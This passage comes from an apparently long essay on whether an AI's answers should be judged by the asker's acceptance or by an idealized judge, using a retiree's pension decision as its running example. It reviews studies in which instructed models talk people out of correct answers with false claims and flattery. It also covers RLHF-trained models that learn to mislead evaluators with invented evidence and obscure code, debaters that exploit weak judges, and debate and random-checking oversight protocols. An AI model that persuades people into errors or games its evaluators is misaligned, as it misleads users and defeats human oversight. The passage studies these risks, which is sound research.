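Ought, which collaborated on the research, now lists the data-collection app as discontinued on its *Predicting Slow Judgments* project page. The language models that the team tried in 2018 were hard to train on so few questions without overfitting, or learning the quirks of the data instead of patterns that apply to new cases. Today's models start with far more knowledge, so researchers can have them simulate an entire deliberation. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) did this for a 2017 deliberative poll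 in South Korea, in which members of the public studied and discussed whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Language-model agents took the same survey and followed the same discussion procedure, and the researchers compared their responses with the real panel's at each stage.

The simulated discussions showed that looking like a deliberation, matching the population's views, and changing views in response to other participants are separate properties. An agent's opinion can change for reasons other than the discussion, so if a simulated retiree switches to the annuity after an hour of simulated argument, a developer has to check whether the arguments caused the switch, for example by rerunning the simulation without them.

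### Estimating what informed people would think

Political scientists can estimate informed opinion without asking anyone to deliberate. In 1996, Bartels applied regression to surveys from six US presidential elections to measure how voting varied with political knowledge among people with similar social and demographic characteristics. He then used that pattern to estimate how each voter would have voted if fully informed.

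The same method would work for pensions. Suppose that among retirees of the same age, health, wealth and family situation, 40% of those who know little about annuities choose one, compared with 70% of those who know a lot. The method would give a poorly informed retiree in this group an estimated 70% chance of choosing an annuity if she were well informed.

Bartels found that a voter's actual probability of supporting a candidate differed from the fully informed estimate by about ten percentage points on average. These differences only partly canceled out across the electorate. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. Bartels later wrote in *How smart is the American voter?* that people's actual choices were about halfway between fully informed ones and a coin flip.

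These estimates assume that well-informed people show what others would think if they learned more. But nobody assigns knowledge at random. Cautious retirees may be more likely to read about annuities and also more likely to want one, whatever they read. Comparing people of the same age and wealth doesn't remove this problem unless the survey also measured caution.

Deliberative polls offer a partial check because they survey people, give them information and let them deliberate, then survey them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s to reveal what a representative sample of the public would think with more time and resources. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared its results with regression estimates for the same people. The two were broadly similar, and both indicated that knowledge strongly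 affects individuals' preferences, that many of these effects cancel out across a group, and that collective opinion would still shift substantially on a significant minority of issues.

This agreement is good evidence that the regression estimates aren't merely an artifact of who is well informed. But a deliberative poll isn't the ideal either, since its participants may be unusual and things other than information can change their minds. In a poll described in openDemocracy's *on knowledge and democracy*, 362 people took part out of an initial sample of 3,500. Participants' measured knowledge in the last survey was 16% higher than the full sample's in the first. It was already 10.9% higher when they arrived, so about two-thirds of the difference existed before the deliberation. They may have read up on the issues beforehand or known more to begin with. They were also better educated than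 the initial sample.

A control group helps separate the effects of a deliberative poll from changes that would have happened anyway. Sanders's *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* used one to study a three-day poll before the 2009 European elections. Compared with the control group, participants became more liberal on immigration, greener on climate change and more favorable to the EU. Sanders tested several explanations, including greater knowledge, the quality of discussion and pressure to conform in small groups. If conformity caused the changes, an idealized judge would have little reason to endorse the new views.

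Group results also hide much of the change in individuals' opinions. In three large deliberative polls, *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that participants changed places relative to one another rather than simply moving in the same direction. The retiree could therefore move toward the annuity while another participant moved away from it, leaving the average unchanged. The support people expressed during discussion strongly predicted changes of opinion, particularly when they gave high-quality justifications. Neither Bartels's method nor a deliberative poll measures what the retiree herself would conclude with full information and no group pressure.

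### Predicting a patient's choices

Doctors treating an unconscious patient need a decision for that particular patient. In most US states, if the patient hasn't named someone to decide, the law picks a relative or other surrogate, who must make the decision the patient would have made if able. This is a modest version of the idealized judge, since it imagines the patient able to decide but doesn't add years of reflection.

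*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports an analysis of 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Each study asked patients whether they would want a treatment in hypothetical scenarios, such as being in a coma after a stroke, and separately asked surrogates to predict the patients' answers. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired responses from 2,595 patients and their surrogates, the predictions were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

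Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a simple rule that was based on what most people wanted and used no information about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

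It isn't clear whether talking about treatment beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues concluded that it doesn't, but *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were more accurate, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after hearing the patient discuss their values.

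High accuracy can hide the same problem as a high acceptance rate. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered several imagined strokes. In one scenario, patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and surrogates predicted 96% of their choices correctly. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and surrogates identified only one of the five who didn't.

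A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Since nearly everyone said yes, chance alone would produce about 95% agreement, so kappa is only (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. In another scenario it was −0.02, slightly worse than chance. A developer who audits pension advice should also correct for chance agreement. If 88 of 100 long deliberations end in favor of the annuity, an AI that recommends it to everyone will agree with 88% of them without using any information about the retirees.

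Software predicts patients' choices about as accurately as surrogates do. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The models used demographic data, information likely to be in health records, or richer data about personal preferences. All three kinds of model were more accurate than the participants' partners, reaching up to 70.6%.

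In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave 28 choices by each of 50 synthetic patients to GPT-4 and asked it to predict 20 more. Each choice was between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate test, its accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then leveled off. Cheng and colleagues generated the patients from the responses of real people with a history of cancer, but synthetic patients can't change their minds after talking to a doctor. GPT-4 is also old now, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what current models can do.

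*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) raises an objection that would apply even to a much better model. The paper considers a language model trained on a patient's messages and other digital records. Marchegiani argues that if those records reveal what the patient wanted, people can read them directly and see more of the context. If they don't, the model will produce something plausible that at best reflects what similar people want. The first half seems too strong, because a model might find a pattern across thousands of messages that no relative has time to read. But the second half describes a real danger for the pension AI, whose prediction about this retiree may really be about retirees like her.

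Another design has the person correct the prediction while she still can. The AI agent in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) uses a person's lifestyle, goals and earlier feedback to predict whether she would want resuscitation, and explains its reasons to her. Her corrections could teach the agent a good deal. But if she agrees with the prediction after reading the reasons, her agreement is partly acceptance after an explanation, so it isn't independent evidence that the agent predicted her view.

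All of these studies compare a prediction with a person's response to a hypothetical case, or with a model of that response. None measures what the patient would want once ill. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* points out that illness can change preferences radically, and that no true answer is available for comparison after a patient loses the ability to decide. Interviewing survivors doesn't solve this, because they already know how the treatment turned out. The studies also don't test whether the person's response was well informed. A surrogate who correctly predicts that a patient would refuse a ventilator is scored as correct even if the patient misunderstood what a ventilator does.

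### Aiming at a verdict nobody can observe

A defender of the idealized-judge standard can reply that truth is often unobservable too. Nobody can observe today how long the retiree will live, but actuaries still try to predict it accurately rather than settle for a number their clients will believe. The idealized judge's verdict can likewise guide the design of a proxy, even though nobody can observe it. A developer who wants to approximate that verdict has reasons to lengthen the deliberation, correct false beliefs and vary the order of the evidence, whereas one who cares only about the acceptance rate has no reason to do so once that rate reaches 95%.

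The comparison with truth works well for factual questions. Actuaries eventually learn when people die, and can use this to correct their tables. But no later event will reveal whether the idealized retiree would put her husband's security ahead of a bequest. The closest check is whether the proxies' views stop changing with more time to think. If retirees' views after a day nearly always match their views after two days, a third day probably won't change much. However, their views could also stay the same because everyone shares a bias that more thinking doesn't remove.

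Proxies are more useful for finding faults in an answer than for confirming it. Suppose a developer tells retirees who have accepted an annuity that it stops paying when they die, and a tenth of them change their minds. That tenth accepted only because they didn't know this fact, so their acceptance can't count as the verdict of a better informed judge. Another fact might change their minds back, but the developer has found a problem with the original explanation without running the ideal deliberation.

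## Explanations that persuade without being correct

The size of the acceptance gap depends partly on how convincing an AI can make a wrong answer sound. Researchers have tested this by having AI systems argue for answers the researchers know are false, or by showing people predictions that are sometimes wrong and recording when people follow them.

### Talking people out of a correct answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on whether people learn to distrust an assistant that keeps misleading them. In the largest, 420 psychology students each answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and rated their confidence. They then received advice on five of the questions. Some talked for up to five minutes with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and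 was allowed to say false things. Others saw only a one-line hint naming an answer.

For the first four questions, the assistant was either always right or always wrong. Half the participants learned the correct answer after each question, and half didn't. The fifth question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many people gave up their correct answer.

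| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance. With feedback, people became much warier of the assistant that had misled them, but also more willing to follow the reliable one when it was wrong. Overall, 42% of people gave up a correct answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a bare hint, so the arguments accounted for much of the persuasion.

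The retiree is closer to the people who got no feedback. She won't learn for decades how long her money would have lasted, and she may ask an AI about a pension only once. She is also unlikely to be 95% confident before she asks. In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, the final round used the question each person was least sure about, and the assistant argued for the right answer about half the time. Without feedback, about 90% of people adopted its answer, whatever its record. With feedback, 61% still adopted the answer of an assistant they had just seen get four questions wrong.

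We can estimate the acceptance gap from these experiments, at least for people who began by disagreeing with the assistant. In rounds where people couldn't tell from the assistant's record whether it was right, AI assistants won them over 81% of the time when arguing for a correct answer and 71% when arguing for a wrong one, a gap of only ten points. The gap was smaller when people were less confident beforehand, so acceptance is least informative on the questions people most need help with. The fitted gap was 17 points for people who were 90% confident in their first answer and about one point for people who were 50% confident.

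Human advisers were less persuasive than GPT-5, but their success depended more on whether the answer was right. In the fourth experiment, other participants argued for assigned answers. On the final question, they succeeded 65% of the time when the answer was right and 33% when it was wrong, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The difference between these two gaps, 32 points and 15, wasn't statistically clear, but it is plausible because people often struggle to defend something false and listeners can notice this.

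In these conversations, flattery predicted successful persuasion even when it came in the assistant's first message and the analysis accounted for how strongly the person had disagreed, though this doesn't prove that flattery caused the success. Newer models may also rely on flattery less. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, but GPT-5 made more misleading statements when arguing for wrong answers.

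### Explanations and ordinary mistakes

The assistants in these experiments had instructions to mislead. In everyday use, an AI usually gives and explains the answer it has predicted to be right. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) studied this case with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Each participant made 20 predictions, either about whether a student would pass a class or about whether someone earned more than a certain amount. For each one, they saw a table of facts about that student or earner and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

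The explanations didn't detectably change people's accuracy, but they did change how often people followed the AI. Only the neutral explanations produced a statistically significant increase over the prediction alone. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations weakened this ability to discriminate, because reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The extremely persuasive explanations seem to have been too persuasive, since reliance tapered off and people took longer to decide.

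These participants learned the correct answer after every prediction, so their results seem to conflict with the finding that feedback helps. But feedback can teach people how often an assistant is right without teaching them which of its answers are wrong. People can ignore an assistant once they learn that it is always wrong, but if it is right 70% of the time, they still have to identify the wrong 30%, and the explanations didn't help these participants do that.

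Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analyzed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each person made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then chose again, which makes it easier to see what the AI changed. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Following the AI helped on balance, raising their overall accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%. However, the AI was right on 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, so people would have done about as well by always agreeing with it.

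Those switching rates combine people who saw no explanation with people who saw highlighted data, a bar chart or a written explanation. Written explanations were the most persuasive, but their effect depended on the reader's experience with AI. Among people with no experience who read one, 76.7% switched when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. Written explanations therefore raised acceptance a great deal in the inexperienced group, but acceptance was only about three points higher when the AI was right than when it was wrong. This analysis was also exploratory, and the two groups may differ in ways other than experience.

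Many people barely read the explanations. In 45% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option, and 87% of people missed it. The AI agreed with everyone's first choice on that question, so people had little reason to read on. Still, this is a problem for any developer who records an answer as "accepted after explanation" when the explanation was only displayed.

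Even a careful reader may miss a flaw in an AI's answer, because the explanation may not describe how the AI reached it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how sensible it seems to people, from its faithfulness to the process that produced the answer. If an AI recommends a fund to a retiree because the fund's name appeared often in its training data, but cites low fees as the reason, the retiree could check the fees carefully and still not find the real weakness in the recommendation.

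### How rewarding acceptance selects for convincing errors

So far, nobody has trained the AI on whether these particular people accept its answers. Once developers do, convincing errors become more common, even if nobody wants them and the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Suppose many retirees ask whether they could draw $1,600 a month from the lump sum forever. The correct answer is that they can't count on it. The wrong answer is that they can, based on the earlier calculation that assumes a 7% return every year. Suppose 70% of askers accept the correct answer after its explanation and 90% accept the wrong one, which is simpler and more welcome. Before training, the AI gives the wrong answer 5% of the time.

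Developers now reward the AI with 1 point for each acceptance. They usually also penalize it for drifting too far from its original behavior. If β is the strength of that penalty, in its standard form, the behavior that scores best satisfies

new odds of the wrong answer = old odds × exp((0.9 − 0.7) / β).

With β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 55, so the AI gives it 74% of the time instead of 5%. The acceptance rate rises from 71% to 85%. A stronger penalty, β = 0.2, would limit the wrong answer to about 12%, but it would also limit how much the AI could usefully learn from the same reward.

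The example assumes that the wrong answer is easier to accept. If the correct answer were easier to accept, the same reward would make the AI more accurate. So rewarding acceptance helps on questions where the truth is easy to explain and hurts where an error is easier to explain.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary training could make models persuade real people without being correct. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgment and were not designed to encourage misleading answers. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, or ten minutes for each program.

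After the models were trained, people approved of their output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, but the output was barely more correct. In one set-up, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers they were given.

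The models had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. In the programming task, they learned to write code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests evaluators usually tried, despite containing errors. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors from the models' internal activity, but the method they used, which had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, did no better than chance.

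The models had about seven billion parameters and were far weaker than today's. Three minutes is also too short to read a 5,000-token passage carefully, so the time limit probably made evaluators depend more on the model's argument. But askers are often in a hurry too, and the retiree's explanation lasts only two minutes.

Later work has looked at whether training AI systems through debate would help. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe two results from 2026 in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In one, training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate training reduced reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted) compared with standard training on AI feedback. Having an opponent may therefore reduce the problem,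 but the debaters are still trying to persuade a judge who can make mistakes.

### Adding an opponent

Carro and colleagues also tested debate on people. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancies, a single copy defended one statement and answered the person's questions. Each participant chose a statement, followed one exchange and chose again.

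Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, which matches an increase from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people. After a consultancy, it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, which matches a decrease from 41 to 39 correct answers among 80 people. The debate result uses only part of the study's 507 human judgments, which were spread across five conditions.

The improvement after debate was statistically significant. But the debate group started almost ten points lower, which left it more room to improve, and some of its rise could be a return toward the 50% expected from guessing. The final accuracies differ by about nine points, and with groups of this size the 95% interval runs from roughly −6 to 24. The study is good evidence that people can correct themselves after a debate, but weaker evidence about how much better debate is than consultancy.

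Even after a debate, about 42% of people chose the false statement. More confident people were correct more often. Among those who had read a debate and reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% were correct, compared with 61% of everyone in that analysis. Combining several people's votes also helped. When votes were weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other had no measurable benefit. A developer could use such a panel to check answers, but the panel's vote is not acceptance by the person who asked.

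Debate did less for AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation of why such results vary. In the paper's version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A critic says whether it agrees, and never has to defend a position it thinks is false. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct.

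Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. With only five pairings, this pattern is more of a promising hypothesis than an established rule.

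The gains came mainly from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the rate at which judges endorsed wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right ones about as often as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

This suggests that a second AI could give the retiree one short critique of the recommendation, and that she may not need to read a long argument. The critic might say, "This assumes 7% every year. Ask what happens if the fund loses 30% in the first year." She can ask the first AI or work it out with a calculator. If the critic only said, "I disagree with this recommendation," she would have to decide which AI to trust, much like the judges that treated an objection as testimony.

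In both studies, though, the researchers used existing models without training them against the opponent. An AI that expects a critic can respond by arguing for more wrong answers, as the earlier calculation about selective evidence showed. An AI trained for acceptance would have a reason to find out which errors critics usually miss, so its developers would have to keep testing whether the critic helps.

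### Checking details at random

In a debate, the person still has to decide which argument is better. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, propose a method that gives eloquence less influence. The person checks randomly chosen details of a claim and accepts the claim only after enough of them pass. The method borrows from interactive proofs in computer science, where a limited checker tests the claims of a much more powerful prover.

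Their running example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. Before talking to the AI, the organizer lists every requirement, such as keeping a certain speaker's two sessions from overlapping. The organizer then draws a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and checks them against the original records. If there are *J* requirements and the schedule has a conflict, each draw has at least a 1 in *J* chance of finding it, whatever the AI says.

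The retiree could use this on the record behind her pension. Suppose her employer calculated the $1,600 from 360 monthly pay entries, and an AI tells her that the entries match her payslips. Suppose also that if this is false, at least 5% of the entries are wrong, and that she always notices a wrong entry when she checks it. Each random check then has at most a 95% chance of passing a false claim. After 59 checks, the chance that all of them pass is at most

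0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049.

So a false claim passes less than 5% of the time. At a minute per check, she needs about an hour, compared with six for the full record. The AI's eloquence doesn't matter, because the AI can't change the payslips and doesn't choose the months.

But she can also make mistakes in the other direction. If she misreads 1% of correct entries and wrongly fails them, and a single failure is enough to reject the claim, she accepts a completely sound record only

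0.99⁵⁹ ≈ 0.55

of the time. More checks would make her safer against false claims and even more likely to reject true ones. Looking again at each failed entry would solve most of this. If her second reading is independent of the first, she wrongly fails only 1 sound entry in 10,000, and accepts a sound record more than 99% of the time. A blurred payslip might fool her twice, however.

Zhang and colleagues allow for a checker who is careless in general. If *q* is the highest chance that a correctly done check passes a false claim, and *c* is the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly, the chance that the check passes a false claim is at most

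1 − c(1 − q).

With *q* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.9, this is 0.955, and the retiree needs 66 checks instead of 59. The guarantee holds even if the AI adapts its replies to everything that has happened so far.

She can also follow her suspicions in choosing what to check, as long as some of the checks stay random. If she flips a coin before each check, drawing a random month on heads and choosing one herself on tails, she needs 119 checks for the same guarantee, even if she never finds anything in the months she chooses. She would probably need fewer if her suspicions are any good.

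The assumption that a false claim leaves many details wrong matters more than any of these refinements. For example, the AI supports its claim that the lump sum will last 295 months at 4% with a table that has one row per month. One early arithmetic mistake could make the conclusion false, but every later row would still follow correctly from the one before, so only 1 row in 295 would fail a check. She would need about 880 random draws to have a 95% chance of finding that row, so checking every row once would be quicker.

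If the arithmetic is perfect but the fund won't earn 4%, every row still passes. The persuasive 7% calculation would pass too. A better claim to check would be that the plan survives each of 200 past sequences of market returns, because a fragile plan would fail on many of them. This assumes the past is a good guide to the future, which it may not be, but at least the assumption is visible.

The protocol's guarantees are mathematical, and nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out the checks. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations, with no human participants, in which one language model questioned another about difficult science and general-knowledge problems. Answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others.

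Checking should still be a good defense against the kind of persuasion in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. When AI assistants argued for wrong answers, 94% of conversations contained a false statement, and the assistants very rarely misled someone using only true statements. A person who could check each statement would therefore usually have found something wrong. An AI trained to get past such checks might behave differently, since it can mislead by leaving things out.

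### Why questions of value resist checking

Zhang and colleagues limit their method to statements that are definitely true or false. "You should take the annuity" may not be one, because whether it is right depends partly on the retiree's priorities, and there is no record like a payslip to check those against.

The most obvious record to check against is what the retiree says she cares about, but unlike the organizer's records, her priorities may change while the AI talks. The check could pass because the AI had changed them, which is also a problem with judging by her final preferences. A list she wrote before the conversation would expose some manipulation, but a mismatch wouldn't show whether the AI had persuaded her or taught her something.

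Random sampling also causes problems. A 5% error rate is meaningful for the pay record because each month counts about equally, but someone's reasons for choosing a pension can differ greatly in importance. A promise to her daughter may outweigh ninety-nine minor considerations that favor the annuity. If she samples considerations at random, she will probably miss the promise, and if she weights them by importance, she has to make the judgment that the check was meant to test.

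In the experiments, people grew warier after learning that an assistant had been wrong on factual questions, but nobody can tell the retiree that she was wrong to put her husband first. Her regret or satisfaction years later would be some evidence, but the AI's advice may have influenced those feelings too. Persuasion is therefore hardest to detect on questions about the asker's own priorities, where the case for using her acceptance as the standard seems strongest.

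### Misleading the idealized judge

This seems to favor the idealized judge. She isn't in a hurry, she knows about bad first years, and an AI can't flatter her because she is hypothetical. The experiments partly support the idea that knowledge protects people. Among those who began with the right answer, the fitted chance that an AI talked them out of it was 82% at 50% confidence and 60% at 90% confidence. But 60% is still high, and confidence is only a rough measure of knowledge.

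The counterargument is that the judge reaches her verdict by deliberating, which exposes her to arguments, possibly far more than the retiree will ever hear. Some of them may be persuasive but wrong. Christiano's worry about text that corrupts its readers is an extreme version of this problem.

Whether more deliberation helps depends on how easily the judge recovers. Suppose each new argument has a chance *a* of leading a judge with the right view into a certain error, and a chance *b* of leading a judge who has made the error back out of it. After a very long deliberation, the chance that she is in error is

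a / (a + b).

If *a* is 0.1% and *b* is 1%, her long-run chance of being in error is about 9%, whether she started out right or wrong. But some errors prevent their own correction. If she becomes convinced that anyone who criticizes annuities is dishonest, later criticism may never persuade her. Longer deliberation makes her more reliable only if she can still change her mind. With *b* = 0, she has a 63% chance of being in error after 1,000 arguments, and the chance keeps growing.

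Consulting more judges of the same kind may not fix this. Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to start from a true belief about a debate's topic and others from a false one, then had them discuss the debate in panels before giving a final answer. On panels made of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time and the wrong one only 8.6% of the time. On panels that mixed different models, they gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time and the wrong one 27.8% of the time. This is a concern for Christiano's considered judgment, where a person mostly consults predictions of what that same person would say, because the person and the predictions may share a weakness that a different kind of judge would notice.

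The AI can also influence the proxy that developers use for the idealized judge. If it wrote the documents that retirees study in a two-day audit, their agreement with it may show only that its arguments still persuade people who have two days to consider them. Material from several independent sources would reduce this risk, though those sources may have used AI too.

Wei Dai, who writes on AI alignment and philosophy, gives a reason to prefer idealized humans despite these problems. If something has already corrupted the user's values, as happened to Alice with her AI assistant, an AI designed to stay under that user's control has no independent standard for correcting them. An AI that aims at what an idealized human would want might notice the corruption and, once it was capable enough, undo it.

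Another researcher replied that the user and a controllable AI could adopt the idealized standard later, when they know more about how to define it. Wei Dai answered that any corruption before the switch would probably remain, because the corrupted user would decide whether to switch and would help choose whom to idealize. For the same reason, an idealized version of Alice built from her current preferences might be better at defending her eating habits. Idealizing her would fix this only if it started from something the corruption hadn't reached, such as her original request, or if her idealized self could still correct the error.

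Wei Dai also suggests that an AI could use superhuman persuasion to reverse the corruption. The user would again experience a very capable AI changing her mind, and she couldn't tell from that experience alone whether it was repairing her values or corrupting them further. He sees a similar difficulty in using AI for philosophy in general. Experiments eventually expose bad scientific theories, but philosophy has no such test, so people may not be able to tell whether an AI is helping or misleading them.

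## The asker's autonomy and the charge of paternalism

Even if no bad argument could fool the idealized judge, the retiree could object that nobody asked the judge. She put the question and she will live on the pension, so she may think that her own verdict should decide whether the answer is good. We can write her objection as an argument with four premises:

1. The question is hers, so she decides what it means and what would count as answering it.
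2. The life is hers, so she has the last word on which pension to take.
3. Whoever has the last word on a choice also has the last word on whether advice about it is good.
4. She exercises that last word by accepting or rejecting the answer after someone explains it.

If all four are true, an answer is good when she accepts it after an explanation, and the idealized judge is irrelevant.

It is mostly true that the question is the asker's. When someone on Reddit asked whether chiropractors are doctors, only that person could say that they wanted to know whether chiropractors can prescribe medicines. But deciding what a question means doesn't determine which answer is correct. And if the letter offering the retiree $300,000 is a scam, her question rests on a mistake, whatever she meant by it.

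If the asker is married, her pension decision also affects her husband, who may live on the pension for years after she dies. For this reason, under US law, a married worker in most private pension plans needs her spouse's written consent to give up his survivor's pension. Under acceptance after explanation, only the asker's judgment counts, so the answer can pass even if her husband hears the same explanation and rejects it.

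The weakest step in the argument is from the asker's right to choose to her authority to judge the advice. A patient may refuse an operation, but refusing doesn't make the diagnosis wrong. The retiree may take the lump sum for any reason she likes, but if her reason is that the fund will earn 7% every year, her right to choose doesn't make that true. The step is more plausible when the advice depends on her priorities. If she cares more about a bequest than a steady income, advice that ignores this is worse advice for her. But she can be wrong about her priorities too, for example if she mistakes anger at her employer for a wish for flexibility.

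The last premise treats acceptance like a signature. Signing the pension form authorizes her employer to pay her one way instead of another. Believing an answer doesn't authorize anyone to do anything, and people can't believe something just by deciding to.

Even real consent carries weight only in the right circumstances. Enoch (2020) points out in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that handing your wallet to a robber doesn't make it his, and that people sometimes consent to their own oppression. He also discusses adaptive preferences, like those of the fox who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. A retiree might similarly learn that she can't afford a bequest and decide she never wanted to leave one. Enoch argues that adaptive preferences are less autonomous when injustice has shaped them. An example might be a woman who accepts the annuity because people have always told her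 that women can't manage money. He is more tentative about what this allows others to do, partly because the person still has a claim to make her own decisions.

These premises support a more modest conclusion, that the retiree should choose her own pension. A developer can agree with that and still grade the AI's advice by another standard. But a developer who uses an improved version of the retiree as the judge may also want to claim that the judge's verdict is really the retiree's own, because she would have agreed to it if she had known enough. This is an appeal to hypothetical consent, which is consent a person didn't give but would have given under stated conditions.

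### Consent that nobody gave

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known objection to appeals to hypothetical agreement in 1975. John Rawls had defended principles of justice as the ones people would agree to in a fair starting position. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

David Enoch, who also questioned the reasons for idealizing judges, examines the same objection to consent in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). According to Enoch, consent is a power to change what other people may do, and it has an effect only when someone uses it. If you are thirsty, it doesn't help that there would have been water here under other conditions. Likewise, the retiree hasn't agreed to anything just because she would have chosen the annuity after a year of study.

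Yet doctors seem right to give blood to an unconscious patient, and part of the reason seems to be that she would agree if she were awake. Another objection is that even here, her reasons for agreeing justify the treatment and the consent adds nothing. Enoch calls this the Transitivity Argument. For the patient, it goes as follows:

1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of her hypothetical consent.
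2. She would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. The "in virtue of" relation is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. Therefore, the transfusion is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. Therefore, her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

The same argument counts against the idealized judge. Suppose the annuity is a good answer because the judge would endorse it, and the judge would endorse it because it protects the retiree if she lives to 97. Then the protection seems to be what makes the answer good, and we don't need the judge to explain why it is good.

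Enoch is willing to grant the first four steps but denies that the fifth follows. He compares hypothetical consent to solubility in water. Several physical structures can make a substance soluble, and if any of them would have had the same biological effect, solubility explains the effect better than the particular structure does. Similarly, the patient might agree to the transfusion because she fears death, loves life, obeys doctors or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible whichever of these is true, what matters is that she would agree, whatever her reason.

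Whether this reply works depends on the hypothetical conditions. Enoch adapts a case from John Stuart Mill in which someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge. You don't share a language and have no time to find an interpreter, so you hold him back. We care whether he would have changed his plans if he had known the bridge was unsafe, whatever his exact reasons. But asking what someone would agree to if he were rational may already involve asking which reasons are good.

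By this test, a slightly idealized judge is easier to defend than a heavily idealized one. If the judge is the retiree herself, only better informed about her medical prospects and tax position, the judge's agreement may matter in its own right. But if a developer makes the judge far wiser so that she will respond to the right reasons, those reasons justify the answer, and calling the verdict the retiree's consent adds little.

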